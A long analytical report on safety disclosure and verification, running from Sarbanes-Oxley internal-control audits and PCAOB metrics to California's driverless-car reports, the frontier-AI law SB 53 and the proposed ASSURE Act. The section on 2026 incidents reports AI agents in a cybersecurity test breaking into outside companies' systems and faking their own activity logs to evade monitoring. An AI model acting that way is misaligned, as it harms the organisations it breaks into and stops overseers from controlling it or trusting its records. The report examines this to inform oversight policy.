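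On land, the Chemical Safety Board has required companies since 2020 to report accidental chemical releases within eight hours if they cause a death, a serious injury or at least $1 million in property damage. In 2024 OSHA began collecting details of individual injuries from workplaces with at least 100 employees in certain hazardous industries. Outsiders can learn more from these details than from a single rate, but the details still cover only injuries that employers chose to record. Most of the 607 releases at Texas City in 2004 would probably have been too minor to report under the board's rule, and neither rule would have required BP to disclose its overdue inspections.

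## Practices checked by auditors: internal controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

At Texas City, no outsider checked whether staff had carried out the startup steps they ticked off. American law requires that kind of check for bookkeeping at listed companies. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 of the act made these companies' financial controls an audited practice, meaning one that an independent party has examined and reported on.

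Section 404 has two main parts, according to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by the investigative arm of Congress. Under section 404(a), a listed company's managers must report each year whether its controls over financial reporting work. Under section 404(b), the company's outside auditor must also test the controls and publish an opinion on them. Smaller and newer companies are exempt from section 404(b), so researchers can compare companies with and without the auditor's check. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can penalise them. The SEC oversees the PCAOB.

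### Controls and material weaknesses

A control is a procedure that prevents errors or fraud in the accounts, or catches them in time. Suppose the paint factory lets one bookkeeper add suppliers to the payment system, approve their invoices and compare the payments with the bank statement. The bookkeeper could invent a supplier of solvents, pay it $40,000 a month and record the money as spending on raw materials. The usual control is to give the three tasks to different people, so that at least two of them would have to collude to commit this fraud.

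The factory's arrangement may be a material weakness, which is a flaw in controls that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error in the published accounts. It counts even if the bookkeeper is honest and the accounts are correct. Like an overdue valve test, it is a problem with a safeguard that can be identified before anything has gone wrong. Managers who know of even one material weakness cannot call their controls effective.

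An auditor tests whether a control would work as designed and whether people use it. At the factory, the auditor might pick 40 payments and look for evidence that someone other than the bookkeeper approved each one. Auditors who check only the accounts do not ordinarily test many of these controls.

Both reports describe the controls at the end of the financial year. If the auditor finds the flaw in June and the factory has fixed it by December, investors may never hear of it. Managers also learn what the auditor found before they publish their own conclusion. In the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to exempt more companies, staff found only two recent cases in which managers and auditors disagreed. The auditor still matters when the two reports agree, because much of its influence comes before either is public.

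The same document gives rates by company size. The first two percentage columns cover 2021 to 2024, and the last covers the 2021 to 2023 accounts.

| Companies | Auditor tests controls | Controls ineffective, yearly average | Ineffective four years in a row | Later corrected a material error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Yes | 5.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Medium | Mostly | 15.7% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Small or low-revenue | No | 41.8% | 24.9% | 5.4% |

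The companies without an auditor's check report far more weaknesses, but size explains at least part of the difference. A company with three people in its accounts department cannot easily divide up the work. The small companies also corrected material errors only slightly more often than the medium ones, perhaps because many have little or no revenue to misstate. (The last column leaves out recently listed small and medium companies, which made more corrections.)

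### Weaknesses that companies did not report

To find out how many weaknesses go unreported, researchers need another record to compare with the reports, just as investigators used hospital claims to check nursing homes' reports of falls. Researchers can use restatements, which are companies' corrections of accounts they have already published, because these often reveal that controls had been weak for some time.

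Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that restated their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only a minority had reported the weaknesses while they were publishing the wrong figures, and that share fell over time. Companies that needed outside capital were less likely to have reported a weakness. This suggests that some omissions were deliberate, since honest oversights should depend less on a company's need for money.

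A later study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu covered 659 companies that filed restatements between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to Global Compliance News, 134 of them, or 20%, had reported material weaknesses before announcing the restatement. Companies report weak controls much more often after a restatement. In a sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023, GAO found that managers cited ineffective controls in 93.

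The auditor's opinion is a better warning than these figures suggest, but auditors still miss most cases. GAO describes a 2023 study of companies that later restated their accounts. Auditors had given 34% of them an adverse opinion on their controls during the period of the error or the year before. They had given the other 66% a favourable opinion, which they revised after the problem became public. In another study in the same review, auditors had reported material weaknesses before 36 of 127 frauds (28%).

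An example shows what an investor can learn from such an opinion. Suppose auditors test the controls of 1,000 companies and give 80 of them adverse opinions, and 30 of the 1,000 later restate their accounts. These numbers roughly match the SEC's rates for large and medium companies. If 34% of the 30 had received adverse opinions, that would be about 10 companies, and the other 20 would have had clean opinions.

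- Of the 80 companies with adverse opinions, 10 restate, or 12.5%.
- Of the 920 companies with clean opinions, 20 restate, or 2.2%.

Companies with adverse opinions are therefore almost six times as likely to restate, so the opinion is informative. Yet seven in eight companies with adverse opinions never restate, and two-thirds of restatements come from companies with clean opinions. This may be why GAO could cite both research linking weak controls with restatements and an industry report that found weak controls did not predict them.

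Restatements are an imperfect check because they miss control weaknesses that caused no error or left an error undetected. Managers who have to explain an ordinary mistake may also describe it as a control weakness.

Companies had little reason to report weak controls early. Rice, Weber and Wu found that, among companies that restated their accounts, those that had reported weaknesses were more likely to be penalized than those that had not, according to the American Accounting Association. Managers who have reported weak controls cannot easily claim later that they did not know about them. The companies that reported weaknesses may also have had worse problems, which would have attracted more penalties anyway. Even so, not reporting a weakness would have looked safer to managers.

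### Companies with and without the auditor's check

*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) studies the exemption for small companies. It compares how audit fees grew at exempt and non-exempt companies (freewritings.law, 2018) and estimates that exempt companies saved $388 million in fees from 2007 to 2014. But operating performance was $719 million lower at companies that failed to report ineffective controls and so did not fix them. For example, a company that cannot count its stock properly may keep buying goods it already has.

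The study also found that failing to report weaknesses delayed a $935 million fall in these companies' market value. This amount should not simply be added to the $719 million, because a delayed fall mainly moves money between investors. Those who buy shares before the bad news pay too much to those who sell. The fall may also partly reflect the same poor performance.

Every exempt company saved on fees, but only a fraction of them bore the losses. The SEC cites the study's estimate that the auditor's check cost a small company about $73,000 a year in fees. If 100 exempt companies each saved that amount, they would save $7.3 million in total. Losses in the same proportion to savings as in the study would be about $13.5 million. If ten companies bore all of those losses, the other 90 would be better off without the check, and an investor could not easily tell which ten were worse off. That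 could help explain why fewer than 6% of exempt companies chose to have their controls audited in 2024.

Other evidence is less favourable to auditors. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* compared companies worth less than $150 million. After small companies had to start publishing managers' reports on internal controls, their risk of material misstatements fell more than that of slightly larger companies whose controls auditors had to check. Managers may therefore improve controls simply because they have to assess them. But the larger companies had been under section 404 since 2004 and may already have made the easiest improvements.

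In 2020, the SEC exempted more companies with revenue below $100 million from having their controls audited. Many stopped the audits, but a 2024 working paper by McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, which the SEC summarizes, found no significant decline in the quality of the exempted companies' controls or accounts. These companies had recently had such audits, and their accounts may have been simpler than most. Controls could also deteriorate slowly, as maintenance did at Texas City.

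The SEC's staff concluded in 2011 that auditors' testing had generally led to the disclosure of weaknesses that managers had not disclosed. Overall, the studies suggest that auditors find problems managers miss or keep quiet about. The size of the benefit today is uncertain because much of the research dates from the rule's first decade.

### The cost and the proposed exemption

GAO looked at 98 companies that lost their exemption from section 404(b) and found that their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, that year. It could not isolate the cost of section 404(b), because auditors charge a single fee for testing the controls and checking the accounts. Companies' internal costs are just as hard to separate, since the same software may serve several purposes, so the total cost of compliance is difficult to report accurately.

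These costs are higher for small companies relative to their size. The House Subcommittee on Capital Markets held a hearing on the subject, *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, in June 2025. In written testimony, Allen and Lewis-Western (2025) argued that financial regulation also has important indirect costs, which may not depend on a company's size.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much wider exemption. Currently, a company generally needs the auditor's check if the public holds at least $700 million of its shares, or at least $75 million if its revenue is $100 million or more. Under the proposal, only companies with at least $2 billion in publicly held shares and five years of reporting would need it. The SEC estimates that 1,596 companies would become exempt, about 60% of those now covered. The companies still covered would account for 93.5% of the total value of publicly held shares.

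The SEC argues that the newly exempt companies would be larger and more established than those already exempt, and that analysts and large investors watch them more closely. The newly exempt companies have also had their controls audited recently, so any deterioration would probably be gradual. But the SEC acknowledges that less effective controls could lead to less reliable accounts, and that these companies' strong controls may partly result from the audits.

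Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objected that lighter disclosure without the auditor's check would become the default for about 81% of the companies the SEC analysed. Congress had designed the exemption for new companies to be temporary, with fixed conditions for ending it. The five-year rule would also apply to new companies of any size, including technology companies worth more than $1 trillion (Umesh, 2026, *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*).

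Audit firms have a financial interest in the outcome. Umesh, citing the Financial Times, reports that they were trying to protect more than $400 million in fees. That is about $250,000 for each company that would be newly exempt, close to the median increase GAO reported. The SEC took comments until 20 July, and in September the proposal was still awaiting approval.

Changing the threshold may also change companies' behaviour. Some studies cited by the SEC found unusually many companies just below earlier thresholds. One found that companies stayed there mainly by raising money through debt instead of shares. They legally avoided the auditor's check of their internal controls, much as a factory can avoid reporting to the Toxics Release Inventory by using slightly less solvent.

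### Measuring the audit firms

Investors usually vote on whether to keep a company's auditor, but they see little of how it did the work. In 2015 the PCAOB listed 28 possible indicators of audit quality. They included inputs such as partners' workloads, training hours and investment in systems that support audits. They also included results, such as restatements and whether auditors had reported control weaknesses in time.

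The board proposed 11 areas of measurement in April 2024 and adopted eight that November. Some figures would have covered a whole audit firm, and others individual audits.

| Indicator | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hours worked by partners and managers | Input | Adopted |
| Weekly workload | Input | Adopted |
| Training hours | Input | Adopted |
| Experience, industry experience and retention of staff | Input | Adopted |
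| Share of hours worked before and after the client's year-end | Conduct | Adopted |
| Restatements by the firm's clients | Outcome | Adopted |
| Senior staff's hours on the riskiest parts of an audit | Conduct | Proposed, then dropped |
| Results of the firm's own quality reviews | Conduct | Proposed, then dropped |
| Investment in systems that support audits | Spending | On the 2015 list, but not proposed in 2024 |

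The board made the changes after receiving comments, and also simplified the calculations and doubled the length limit for a firm's explanation of a figure to 1,000 characters, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Adopts New Audit Firm Reporting Standards*. Most of the adopted figures could come from time sheets and personnel files. The dropped measures in the table depend more on a firm's own judgement about which parts of an audit are risky or whether a colleague's work was good enough. Investment has the same problem as the paint factory's new roof, because an audit firm that also sells tax advice must decide how much of a computer system's cost to count as spending on audits.

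Hours are easier to define, but they can still mislead. A partner may spend extra time on an audit because the firm is careful or because the client's books are disorganized. The audit firm also keeps its own time sheets, so an overworked team could make its workload look lighter by not recording evening work.

Restatements come closer to what investors care about, but they are too rare to be a reliable way to rank small audit firms. If 2.5% of clients restate each year, a firm with 20 clients can expect one restatement every two years and will have none in about 60% of years. A firm with 1,000 clients can expect 25 a year, with random variation of about 20%. A careless auditor may also have few restatements for years, because clients restate only after someone finds an error.

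Investor advocates had long asked for more consistent information to use when voting on auditors, according to Thomson Reuters' *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules*. The PCAOB's board was divided. Its *Docket 041* lists statements from several members supporting the proposal and one from Christina Ho asking whether it would help or harm investors. The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, warned that the rules could drive small and medium-sized firms out of auditing listed companies (WICPA, 2025).

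The PCAOB withdrew the metrics rule on 11 February 2025, before the SEC had approved it (SEC, *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules*, 2025). It also withdrew a companion rule that would have required audit firms to submit financial statements and report more about their fees and ownership (King & Spalding, *PCAOB Withdraws Proposed Rules on Firm and Engagement Metrics and Firm Reporting*, 2025). No audit firm reported under either rule, so nobody knows whether the figures would have helped investors or how firms would have gamed them.

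A 2024 PCAOB standard required the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls. In 2026 the board proposed dropping that requirement, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. The SEC approved amendments to the standard in November, and it was due to take effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026).

### When the client pays the auditor

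A company pays the auditor who tests its controls, and an auditor who reports too many weaknesses may lose the client. The audit firm has more to lose if it also earns money from other services, such as tax advice. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bans auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. It also makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, but the company still pays.

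*Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* examined the first reports under section 404, which covered 2004. It compared 56 companies that reported material weaknesses only in an amended report with 344 that reported them in their original report. Companies were more likely to have to amend their report if a larger share of their auditor's fees was for services other than the audit. Rice and Weber also found that companies that paid more for such services were less likely to report the weaknesses they had.

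Both results are in the direction that a conflict of interest would predict, but neither proves that auditors ignored weaknesses to keep a client happy. Larger companies were also more likely to amend their reports, and they may both buy more services and have weaknesses that are harder to find. Either way, an outsider cannot tell from a clean opinion how thoroughly the auditor checked.

The PCAOB puts some pressure on auditors in the other direction. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the hours its auditors spent testing controls had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and blamed the PCAOB's changing requirements. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007. If both are right, fear of a bad inspection made the auditors do more work under the same rules. This is only one company's experience, and the extra hours may have produced more paperwork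 than scrutiny.

Auditors of safety practices, including those who review AI developers, would need a similar inspector with the power to penalise them for missing serious problems. Companies that hide weaknesses would also have to face larger penalties than those that report them. The auditors would need a standard that defines a serious weakness and how much testing is enough. Otherwise, one auditor might pass a refinery because it has a written startup procedure, while another fails it because operators ignore the procedure.

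Safety auditors may find it harder to get access to evidence than financial auditors do. A financial auditor can ask a company's bank to confirm the company's balance. At Texas City, the best evidence that operators were overfilling the tower was in the refinery's own computers, and an auditor could have seen it only with BP's permission or a legal right to look.

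## Incident reports for AI systems: driverless cars and frontier models in California

Developers of AI systems also keep most of the evidence of what goes wrong on their own computers. A law can make them report incidents, but only after someone defines what counts as one. California has required these reports for driverless cars since 2014 and for frontier AI models since January 2026. In both cases, the definition largely determined what outsiders learned.

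### Miles per disengagement

In September 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began requiring permits to test self-driving cars on public roads. Permit holders had to report each year how many miles their cars had driven themselves and how many disengagements they had. A disengagement was a switch out of automated driving because the technology had failed or the test driver had to take over for safety.

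Journalists divided the miles by the disengagements and ranked the companies. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu ranked ahead of Waymo, Google's sister company, with 18,050 miles per disengagement against Waymo's 13,219. But Baidu's cars had driven only 108,300 miles with six disengagements, while Waymo's had driven 1.45 million miles with 110. Six disengagements are so few that, allowing for chance, Baidu's long-run figure could have been between about 8,300 and 49,000 miles.

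Companies also had to decide which takeovers safety had required, and their counts depended on the definitions they used. Google's report for September 2014 to November 2015 covered 424,000 miles. Google said its cars had switched out of automated driving many thousands of times over that distance, mostly for routine reasons. It replayed drivers' takeovers in a simulator to decide which ones to report. It reported 341 disengagements, of which 272 were failures that the car had detected and 69 were takeovers for safety. In the simulator, the car would have hit something in 13 of those 69 cases.

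Apple changed its definition of a disengagement partway through a reporting period. In its report for 2018, it averaged about one disengagement per mile, because it had at first counted almost every takeover. From July of that year it counted only those it considered important, and reported 28 in about 56,000 miles, or one every 2,000 miles.

A company could also improve its ratio by choosing easy roads. Suppose its cars disengage once every 10,000 miles on motorways and once every 1,000 miles in city centres. If they drive 50,000 miles on each, they will have 55 disengagements, or one every 1,818 miles. If the company moves 40,000 of the city miles to motorways, the total falls to 19, or one every 5,263 miles. The ratio has almost tripled with the same software, and the company has given up most of the driving it would have learned the most from. Worse, it could tell its test drivers to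 wait longer before taking over.

The reports also left out a growing share of automated driving. They covered tests but not the commercial services that some companies later received permits to run. Tesla reported no miles in most years because its driver assistance system required human supervision and so did not count as self-driving under the state's rules. Waymo and its competitor Cruise, which had some of the best ratios, said in 2020 that disengagements were a poor way to compare companies.

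### Crash reports and what replaced disengagements

Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The requirement applies in every state and covers driver assistance systems like Tesla's as well as driverless cars.

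Companies can use a narrow definition to avoid reporting a disengagement more easily than a crash. A crash often leaves a damaged car, a police report or an insurance claim, and the other driver can complain. But NHTSA does not collect the miles each company drives, so readers cannot tell from its figures alone whether a company with 40 crashes is more dangerous than one with four. Comparisons with human drivers are also difficult because NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about some 60% of crashes that only damage property, while driverless car companies have had to report even slight bumps.

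A company can also report a crash and leave out the most important part. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but did not mention the dragging, which its car had recorded on video. The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another government agency, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report.

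Regulators have since changed both systems. In June 2025, NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five and stopped requiring reports of some minor ones, including driverless-car crashes that hurt nobody and caused less than $1,000 of damage. In April 2025, the DMV proposed replacing the yearly disengagement report with more frequent reports on miles driven, system failures, hard braking and cars immobilized in traffic. The state adopted this change in its 2026 rules.

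Counts of these events depend less on a company's opinion of what safety required. A sensor can record hard braking above a fixed threshold, and bystanders can see a car blocking the street. San Francisco's fire department had kept its own log of driverless cars that got in its way. Companies can still lower their counts by choosing easy roads, and braking hard to avoid a child counts against a company as much as braking hard for a plastic bag.

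### What SB 53 requires

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, is narrower than the bill its author, state senator Scott Wiener, first proposed. That bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts, and their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 followed that report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

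The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties are:

- Safety frameworks: developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and follow it. It has to describe how they test for catastrophic risks, choose safeguards, use outside evaluators, respond to incidents and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.
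- Transparency reports: when these large developers release a new model, they must summarize their assessments of its catastrophic risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Smaller ones publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.
- Summaries on internal use: large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.
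- Incident reports: all frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a pathogen, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

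The frameworks, transparency reports and summaries disclose safety conduct, and developers largely write their own standards. For example, a developer must explain how it approaches outside evaluation but does not have to hire an evaluator. A developer that promises little has less to comply with, much as PG&E could easily meet the targets it had proposed for itself. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

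Compliance is also hard to check. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The arrangement resembles Sarbanes-Oxley's requirement that managers report on their own controls, but without an auditor to test them.

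New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's before signing it that December. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice vary the deadline with severity, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The EU code's deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property.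 Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, whether or not anyone is hurt.

### The break-ins of 2026

In June and July 2026, AI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI gained unauthorized access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own models had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

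At a state legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the OpenAI break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not intended to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The site reported that the law did not cover the other companies' incidents either.

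The legislature had considered a wider definition. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) describes the bill as it stood in July 2025. The table compares that version with the law.

| Critical safety incident | Bill in July 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration | Always | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
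| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes about | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property rights | If it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Unless it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | Same exception, and it must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

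The words "causing death or bodily injury", which limit the loss-of-control category, most clearly excluded the break-in. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt. Under the July version, damage to property rights would have been enough. That might well have covered the attack on Hugging Face, since a company usually has to spend money investigating and repairing a break-in.

The law mentions autonomous cyberattacks only in its definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties. Legislators had therefore foreseen this kind of event, but they set the threshold far above the harm done in this case.

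The exclusion is less clear for deception. Outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which could count as deceiving OpenAI to get around its monitoring. The statute's exception for evaluations applies only to deception, and only when the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior", although Mission Local describes the law as covering only incidents outside an evaluation. A cybersecurity test measures whether a model can hack, so the exception would not apply unless OpenAI had also designed the test to provoke deception.

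The developer would then have to report the deception only if it demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law does not define how large an increase is material, and the developer decides first, because it knows about the incident before anyone else. One company could reasonably treat the forged logs as a sign that its models might escape its control in a more dangerous setting, while another could call them a side effect of an unusual test. The DMV had the same problem with test drivers' takeovers, but here there are far fewer events and no outside record of how many there were.

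Legislators deliberately narrowed the definition of an incident. In a second analysis that September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed changes made "to address opposition concerns", including one that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Legislators also dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made developers' assessments of internal use confidential.

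Limiting reports to actual harm makes it easier to tell what must be reported, because a death is easier to recognize than an increase in risk. The state also receives fewer reports about trivial events. But this limit excludes precursors, such as a well kick that a crew brings under control. SB 53 mainly requires reports of the equivalent of tier 1 events in the oil industry's four-tier system.

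### How the public found out

OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in and let two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. The public therefore learned much more than SB 53 required, but OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. According to Mission Local, the groups could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

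These limits excluded most of what a regulator would want to know about the company's conduct. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had said little about OpenAI's organizational failures. Calvin's group sponsored SB 53 and wants stricter rules, but the dates support his criticism, because a study that starts on 26 June cannot show what managers did about the warnings in May.

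Voluntary disclosure also missed at least one incident. In September, Reuters reported that autonomous agents it linked to OpenAI had taken over a German website in May. OpenAI had not previously disclosed the incident. Anyone relying on the company's announcements would have dated the first of these incidents a month too late.

Even if SB 53 had covered the break-in, the public would probably have learned little from the report. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal publisher. Each year from January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The office may also share individual reports with other parts of government.

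Like other anonymized incident reports, the summary will be nearly useless for comparing companies. If it lists three incidents, readers will not know whether they came from three developers or one. It could also list no incidents at all. The office interprets the law as excluding the best-known AI incident of 2026 from the summary.

The deadline leaves room for judgement too. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, but irregular activity may continue for weeks before anyone at the company identifies it as one. A company that investigates slowly can therefore report later without missing its deadline.

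Other parts of SB 53 did not fill the gap. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model to others, but the Hugging Face agents were being tested internally. Developers must also send the state their assessments of risk from internal use, but only as confidential summaries. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

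### Who should verify

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards". Supporting safeguards in general does not settle which incidents a company should have to report, or who may examine its records.

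Wiener went further, telling Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. This is plausible, because the bill would have required a report when a model's autonomous behaviour, or a critical failure of the controls on it, demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. But a company could have argued that the risk had not demonstrably increased. The bill's yearly audits might have made more difference, because an auditor could have asked about the irregular activity in May without waiting for OpenAI to classify it.

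Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, told the site that they had no regrets, and Khanna argued for federal regulation instead. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law* (2026).

A year after SB 53 became law, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examined how California should carry it out. Scott Singer led the writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The report describes a division of labour in which developers, who have most of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify the developers' claims. It defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit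 to rules that new technology could soon make obsolete.

The division of labour depends on a regulator that can do its part. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services receive and review reports, but does not require developers to open their records to an independent evaluator. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California needs stronger evaluation and assessment, and must ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents. They expect incidents to become more frequent and more consequential. Their report is well placed to influence how the state uses the law, because one of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Another writer has joined Anthropic, and an adviser on the report has joined OpenAI.

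Mandatory audits would be a stronger form of verification. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want them, but lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do and where audits can go wrong. Outside assessments of AI systems have generally used much less non-public information than financial audits. For example, an evaluator who sees only a model's answers to test questions cannot tell whether managers ignored a warning.

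### The ASSURE Act

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, to strengthen SB 53. Her summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), says it is "unclear" whether any of the past year's incidents met SB 53's reporting threshold. This is more cautious than Snow's answer at the hearing, and it fits the uncertainty about deception. AB 1 would explicitly cover the summer's loss-of-control incidents.

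In *RTFB*, a commentary endorsing the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that the bill would lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ operations and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, as a catastrophic risk.

| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins like those of 2026 | Not reportable, according to the state | Reportable |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 24 hours |
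| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Computing power that makes a model "frontier" | Over 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| "Large" developer | Revenue over $500 million a year | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Independent evaluators | Developer describes how it uses them | State assigns them to work inside large developers |

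AB 1's largest change is to have outside evaluators oversee the developer itself, rather than only test a model it is about to release. Developers would also have to assess a frontier model's catastrophic risks before using it internally. This requirement would close part of the gap exposed by the Hugging Face attack, which happened before any release. Evaluators' ability to catch such an attack would depend on whether they could read the agents' logs and internal alarms without relying on the company to select them.

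If the state assigned evaluators, developers would not choose their own, which would remove one conflict of interest that financial auditors face. Evaluators could still become too friendly with the people they work beside. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at one nuclear plant. AI evaluators may also hope for a job at the company they are evaluating, since few other employers need their skills.

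The Office of Emergency Services would gain the power to issue emergency orders requiring a developer to contain an incident or disclose information about it. With that power, the office could have asked OpenAI about what happened in May even if the company's chosen investigators had agreed not to ask.

Faster reports would probably be less complete. A developer may not know within 24 hours how many systems its agents entered. NHTSA has given car companies more time to report. But notice within a day could help the victim of a break-in limit the damage, and SB 53 already lets developers amend a report when they learn more.

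Companies could avoid the bill's strongest requirements by reclassifying spending to stay under its new threshold for a large developer. A company that spends $105 million on frontier research, for example, could book $6 million of it as ordinary product development. The leading developers spend far too much for this to work, so the main risk is that a smaller one escapes oversight. Under SB 53, by contrast, a company would have to disguise its revenue, which auditors already check.

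A wider definition also leaves open how to count incidents. The attack on Hugging Face could be one incident or 700, depending on whether a report covers an attack or an agent. To compare developers, an outsider would also need to know how much work their agents had done, just as crash counts are hard to compare without miles driven. A developer that finds five unauthorized intrusions in ten million agent tasks has a lower rate than one that finds one in 100,000, if both look equally hard. If the second developer barely monitors its agents, even the rates will be misleading, and an embedded evaluator may be the only outsider who can tell.

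AB 1 still has to pass the legislature. Another bill introduced the same day, SB 27, would go further and set minimum spending on safety and security.

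## Safety spending at frontier AI developers: pledges, reports and proposals

In July 2023, OpenAI made the AI industry's best-known promise about safety resources. It set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, it said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to that problem over the next four years.

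The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (computing power). Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team's computing budget had never come close to 20%.

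### A promise with several meanings

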